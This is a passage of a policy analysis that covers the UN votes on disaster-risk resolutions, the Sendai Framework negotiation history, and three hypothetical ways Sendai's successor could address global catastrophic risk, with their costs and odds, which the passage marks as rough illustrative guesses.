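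Only the United States voted against the resolution. The Assembly had adopted the previous year's text without a vote, according to the United Nations' *Disaster risk reduction* (2024). The United States' objections went beyond disasters. All 41 resolutions from the economic committee went to a recorded vote in 2025, and the day before the committee voted on the disaster text, American delegates said that the United States would disengage from most of the committee's resolutions, according to a transcript, the United Nations' *Deuxième Commission, 21e séance plénière* (2025). They complained that the texts recycled old disputes and did nothing for peace and security, and that the UN could not afford so many reports and conferences. They wanted resolutions to be "short, actionable, and forward-looking".

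The United States Mission to the United Nations' *Long Form Explanation of Position with Respect to All Resolutions* (2025) says of another committee's texts that voting no "did not signal an argument over the merits of certain noble causes". The same is probably true of the disaster vote. If so, better wording on catastrophic risk would be unlikely to win American support by itself, but it would not be the reason for losing it either.

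The committee's votes in November, listed in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025), show where other governments disagree:

| Committee text | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 178 | 1 | 0 |
| Disaster risk reduction | 177 | 1 | 0 |
| International financial system | 167 | 3 | 8 |
| External debt | 126 | 3 | 49 |
| International trade | 124 | 2 | 47 |

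Grenada cast one of the three votes against the debt text by mistake, having meant to support it. The abstentions on debt and trade came mostly from richer countries. Disasters are among the least divisive subjects on the committee's agenda, but they would probably become more divisive if a disaster text made firm demands about money.

Argentina is an example of how much the wording matters. It joined the United States in opposing the texts on trade, debt and the financial system, but voted for the one on disasters. It reminded the committee that it had withdrawn from the Pact for the Future and its annexes, according to a United Nations transcript. Supporters of a catastrophe clause may want to justify it by citing one of those annexes, the Declaration on Future Generations. Citing it could lose Argentina's vote and would add little, because the case for preparing does not depend on the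 declaration.

### How "substantially" replaced the percentages

The first full draft of Sendai, from October 2014, had five targets with blank spaces for percentages. Delegates never filled them in, partly because many countries had poor records of past losses, so a cut of 30%, for example, would have had no reliable baseline. A single very large earthquake could also cancel out a decade of progress in reducing deaths. Richer countries probably also worried that poorer countries could respond to a numerical target by saying they would meet it only if someone paid.

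The worry about records was justified. UNDRR's revisions raised the baseline for disaster deaths by about 31% between 2024 and 2026. If governments had promised to reduce the rate by 30%, the revisions alone could have determined whether they succeeded.

In the dispute over finance and technology, richer states wanted to keep their help voluntary and to transfer technology only on agreed terms. The compromise was target F, which promises "adequate and sustainable support" without naming a sum. The five targets in the October draft did not include it. Developing countries got it because they were a large bloc and cared about it enough to hold up the rest of the agreement.

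Negotiators settled the argument about conflict and foreign occupation by deleting both phrases. Each side could accept having no mention of the issue more easily than the other side's wording. References to a "loss of sunlight" or a "severe pandemic of any origin" would therefore be safer than references to nuclear war or a deliberate attack.

Governments added a target late in the negotiation, so a catastrophe clause might still be added after a draft exists. But they added that target for a bloc of well over a hundred countries, and accepted it only after removing any number that could bind them.

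### What the health advocates had

The public-health community is a closer model for existential-risk researchers, because it also wanted to add hazards that the Hyogo Framework had largely ignored. It succeeded, and the Sendai Framework mentions health more than 30 times.

Health advocates had several advantages in the Sendai negotiations. The World Health Organization took part with its own staff and mandate. Scientists on the disaster office's advisory group, such as Virginia Murray of England's public health agency, knew both health and disaster risk and could suggest precise wording. Thailand, which later hosted the Bangkok meeting on health and disasters, co-chaired the preparatory committee with Finland. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa was killing thousands of people while delegates negotiated, so advocates did not have to persuade them that an outbreak could be a disaster.

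Their requests were also easy to accept. They asked for safer hospitals, trained health workers and cooperation on health rules that countries had already agreed. Every government had a health ministry that could explain these measures to its diplomats and later carry them out.

Existential-risk researchers have worked with UNDRR, and several of their requests would be easy to grant, such as adding a global catastrophe scenario to the national risk assessment. But they lack a powerful organisation that wants the change. Even UNDRR left global catastrophic risk out of the public summary of its plans to 2030. UNDRR reports that the 2026–2027 priorities of the UN's leadership group on disaster risk include early warning, inclusion and better risk governance, which is what most of the disaster-risk field wants.

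No country has a ministry for global catastrophes. The prime minister's office or the civil protection agency would be the most likely home for the subject, but neither usually sends the diplomats who negotiate disaster texts. No government has publicly championed its inclusion in Sendai's successor. Switzerland would be a plausible sponsor, since it already stores food and rehearses for long power cuts. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which lead the Group of Friends of Future Generations, are also possible. Japan has hosted all three world conferences on disasters and would have more influence than any of these countries if it hosted a fourth.

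The Group of Friends for Disaster Risk Reduction, an informal UN coalition of more than 40 member states, could introduce the idea. But one member chose not to take part in *Second World Summit for Social Development*, a statement that Norway delivered for the group. If the group's members can't always agree on ordinary disaster risk reduction, they will need some persuading to take up extinction risk.

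The largest difference may be the lack of an obvious crisis. Interest in pandemics has faded since COVID-19. Rapid progress in AI has made governments more worried about it, but most will raise their concerns with AI bodies, or with Washington and Beijing. A disaster negotiator could reasonably ask why the subject needs another forum. The best answer is that disaster agencies will have to deal with the consequences if efforts elsewhere fail.

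### Money and the UN's cuts

UNDRR is a small office funded mainly by voluntary contributions of a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Most of that money comes from a handful of governments and the European Commission, and they often choose what it is spent on. The UN's regular budget pays for only a small part of UNDRR's work.

The wider UN is shrinking. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, $270 million less than in 2025, and IISD, a research institute that follows UN talks, reports almost 19% fewer staff posts. The UN links the cuts to a shortage of cash and to UN80, Guterres's reform programme, which aims to reduce duplication and match resources to mandates. The cuts affect UNDRR less than offices that depend on the regular budget, but they will still affect the negotiation, because meetings and translation cost money and supporters of any new programme will have to show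 that nobody else is already doing the work.

Aid is also falling. UNDRR's 2025 annual report describes a "new reality of diminishing global solidarity and assistance" for developing countries. Even in the better years between 2010 and 2019, by UNDRR's count, only about 50 cents of every $100 in development aid went to reducing disaster risk before disasters happened. Emergency response received more than twenty times as much.

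Preparing for global catastrophes would compete fairly directly for money with preparing for more common disasters. According to UNDRR, the benefits of disaster risk reduction in high-risk, low-income countries regularly exceed ten times the cost, and a donor can at least check such figures against past floods. An aid minister with a fixed budget would need a good reason to move money from cyclone shelters to a plan against volcanic winter, and would face criticism if the next cyclone killed people who lacked shelters.

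Voluntary funding helps supporters of catastrophic-risk work because a single donor can start something that 193 governments would never agree to finance. The Simon Institute has already paid for a literature review and a survey in this way. But developing countries could see the result as a project of rich donors, a criticism close to the one Cremer and Kemp make of the field. Money from several governments, including some in the G77, would weaken that criticism.

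### What different governments want

The Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2026) gives a fair idea of developing countries' starting position. In September, ministers committed themselves to a "just and equitable international economic order" that would end poverty and raise living standards. They stressed sovereignty and non-interference before turning to economics. They also wrote of acting "for the benefit of present and future generations", so they already use the language of long-term duty. But a small island state that loses a large part of its GDP to one hurricane will want help with hurricanes before help with global catastrophic risk.

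Food could be the strongest link between these priorities and catastrophic risk. Poorer countries that import much of their grain would benefit more from an agreement to keep trade open during a global harvest failure than from a paragraph about existential risk. Such an agreement would be politically difficult for grain exporters, because in a very bad year their own voters would want them to keep the food at home.

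European governments were the most vocal supporters of the Emergency Platform, and they are likely to support wording on global shocks. But they provide much of UNDRR's money and will resist anything that looks like a new fund. They also dislike the new practice of voting on texts that used to pass by consensus. Russia and China voted for resolution 80/137.

The United States matters most for AI because so many of the leading companies are American. It can't stop the UN General Assembly from launching talks on Sendai's successor. In 2026 it cast the only vote against the arrangements for a 2028 review of cooperation among developing countries, which passed 158 to 1, according to the United Nations. Governments could also adopt the final agreement over American objections, but that would break with the consensus reached at Sendai and make it easier for American agencies and companies to ignore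 the agreement.

The American position may change before the talks end. A new president takes office in January 2029, so a different administration will probably negotiate the final text if governments finish it in 2030. The United States also has its own law on assessing catastrophic risk. A test call or a rehearsal fits its request for "short, actionable" texts better than most UN proposals do. For now, supporters might do best to design something that American agencies could join later without their diplomats having to vote for it.

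The new Secretary-General, who takes office on 1 January 2027, will also matter. Guterres has pushed the UN to discuss catastrophic and existential risks, and he appointed UNDRR's current head, Kamal Kishore. Even so, the summary of his 2025 report on Sendai describes risks as increasingly systemic and connected, and made worse by climate change, biodiversity loss and inequality (United Nations). His successor could ask UNDRR for a more ambitious draft, but may spend the first year or two dealing with budget and staff cuts.

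### Three possible versions

No government has proposed the three versions of a successor below. Their wording and costs are invented to make the choices easier to compare, and the odds are rough guesses that assume governments adopt a new framework. Governments have little money and many other negotiations under way, so they could instead extend Sendai by five or ten years. People in the field who want to keep its goals and targets might welcome that. An extension would probably leave no room for a new target, but the Assembly could still add a voluntary programme through one of its yearly resolutions.

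### Recognition in the preamble

The simplest version would add a sentence to the opening paragraphs. It could recognise that "some disasters may exceed the capacity of all States to assist one another" and that new technologies, including AI and biotechnology, may cause them.

A sentence on global catastrophic risk in the framework would give existential-risk researchers something to cite, and would give UNDRR some protection if a member state asked why it was studying the subject. It would take a few hours to negotiate. Few governments would object strongly, though the United States might vote against the whole text for other reasons. Practitioners would object more, because they already think they have too many concepts to explain to local officials.

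The practical effect would be small at first. Sendai's wider scope did not lead most countries to report their COVID-19 deaths, and a preamble carries less weight than a scope clause. But wording can matter later if someone uses it, as governments and experts did when they agreed the Bangkok Principles. The experts who revise the UN's definitions could use the new sentence to justify a category above "large-scale disaster", provided somebody had a draft ready.

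A new framework has perhaps a 90% chance of mentioning AI or other new technologies as a source of risk, because governments already did so in resolution 80/137. The chance of a sentence about disasters that no outside help could relieve is closer to 50%, because the idea is less familiar and some delegates will think it alarmist.

### A voluntary workstream

A more useful version would ask UNDRR to organise a voluntary programme for countries. Members would try out capacity indicators, such as the test call and the rehearsed plan, take part in a shared exercise, and publish what they learned every three years. The framework would need only a paragraph inviting countries to join.

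Food-importing countries would gain most from the exercise, because they would find out which suppliers they share with their neighbours. Countries like Switzerland and Finland would get credit for preparations they have already made. UNDRR would gain a role that no specialised body now fills.

The cost would be modest. Suppose UNDRR hired four specialists at $250,000 a year each, spent $500,000 a year on an exercise, and gave twenty poorer countries $100,000 a year each to take part. The total would be $3.5 million a year, or about 0.1% of the UN's regular budget. That would still be a noticeable expense for UNDRR, so the programme would need its own donors. More than half of the money would go to poorer countries, because without that support the G77 could fairly call the programme a club for rich governments.

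Some officials would say the programme duplicated exercises by the WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency. UNDRR could respond by choosing scenarios that neither agency covers, such as a year without food imports. Developing countries might also fear that voluntary indicators will later become conditions for aid. A promise not to rank countries would help, but it would also make the results less embarrassing and so less effective.

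If twenty or thirty countries joined, officials would know whom to call, rehearsals would show that some plans don't work before anyone had to rely on them, and other governments could copy what worked. The main weakness is that governments that already prepare well would join first, and the countries whose collapse would most harm others might stay out.

The chance that governments will write a programme like this into the framework is maybe one in three. Such a programme is more likely to exist in some form by 2031, because a few governments and a donor could start it without anyone else's permission.

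### A dedicated global target

The most ambitious version would add an eighth target, which could follow the pattern of target E: "Substantially increase the number of countries that have assessed, and rehearsed for, a disaster in which no outside help is available." The framework would also set up formal links with the WHO, the UN's food agencies and the scientific panel on AI, so that warnings and new findings reached national disaster offices.

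The wording avoids percentages of deaths or losses, which caused problems for the Sendai targets. It would also give governments something easy to count. As with the national strategies under target E, the number would probably rise quickly, but it might include many plans that nobody had seriously tested.

Assessments and rehearsals would not be very expensive. If 150 countries each spent $300,000 every three years, the worldwide cost would be $15 million a year. Grain reserves would cost far more. For a country of 20 million people, three months of grain at half a kilogram per person per day comes to 900,000 tonnes, or $225 million at $250 a tonne, excluding storage. A government that rehearsed its response to a year without imports would soon find that it needed a reserve like this, and its finance ministry would expect that expense before the rehearsal began.

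Practitioners would object that the space should go to local action or prevention. Several governments would dislike having the UN count their preparations for a national collapse, since a bad result could embarrass them or help an enemy. The United States would object to another reporting duty. The links would also need the consent of each partner's governing body, so governments could agree to them in the disaster talks and then see them stall in those bodies in Geneva or Rome.

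The history of target F suggests that an eighth target would need the G77's support. Developing countries might support one if it came with money for food reserves and a promise from exporters not to cut off sales. But donors and grain exporters would find those terms the hardest to accept, and without them the target would mostly mean extra work for poorer countries. The chance of a dedicated target therefore looks like about one in twenty. It would rise sharply if a severe pandemic or a large AI accident happened during the talks, though delegates would then probably write the target for the disaster they had just seen.
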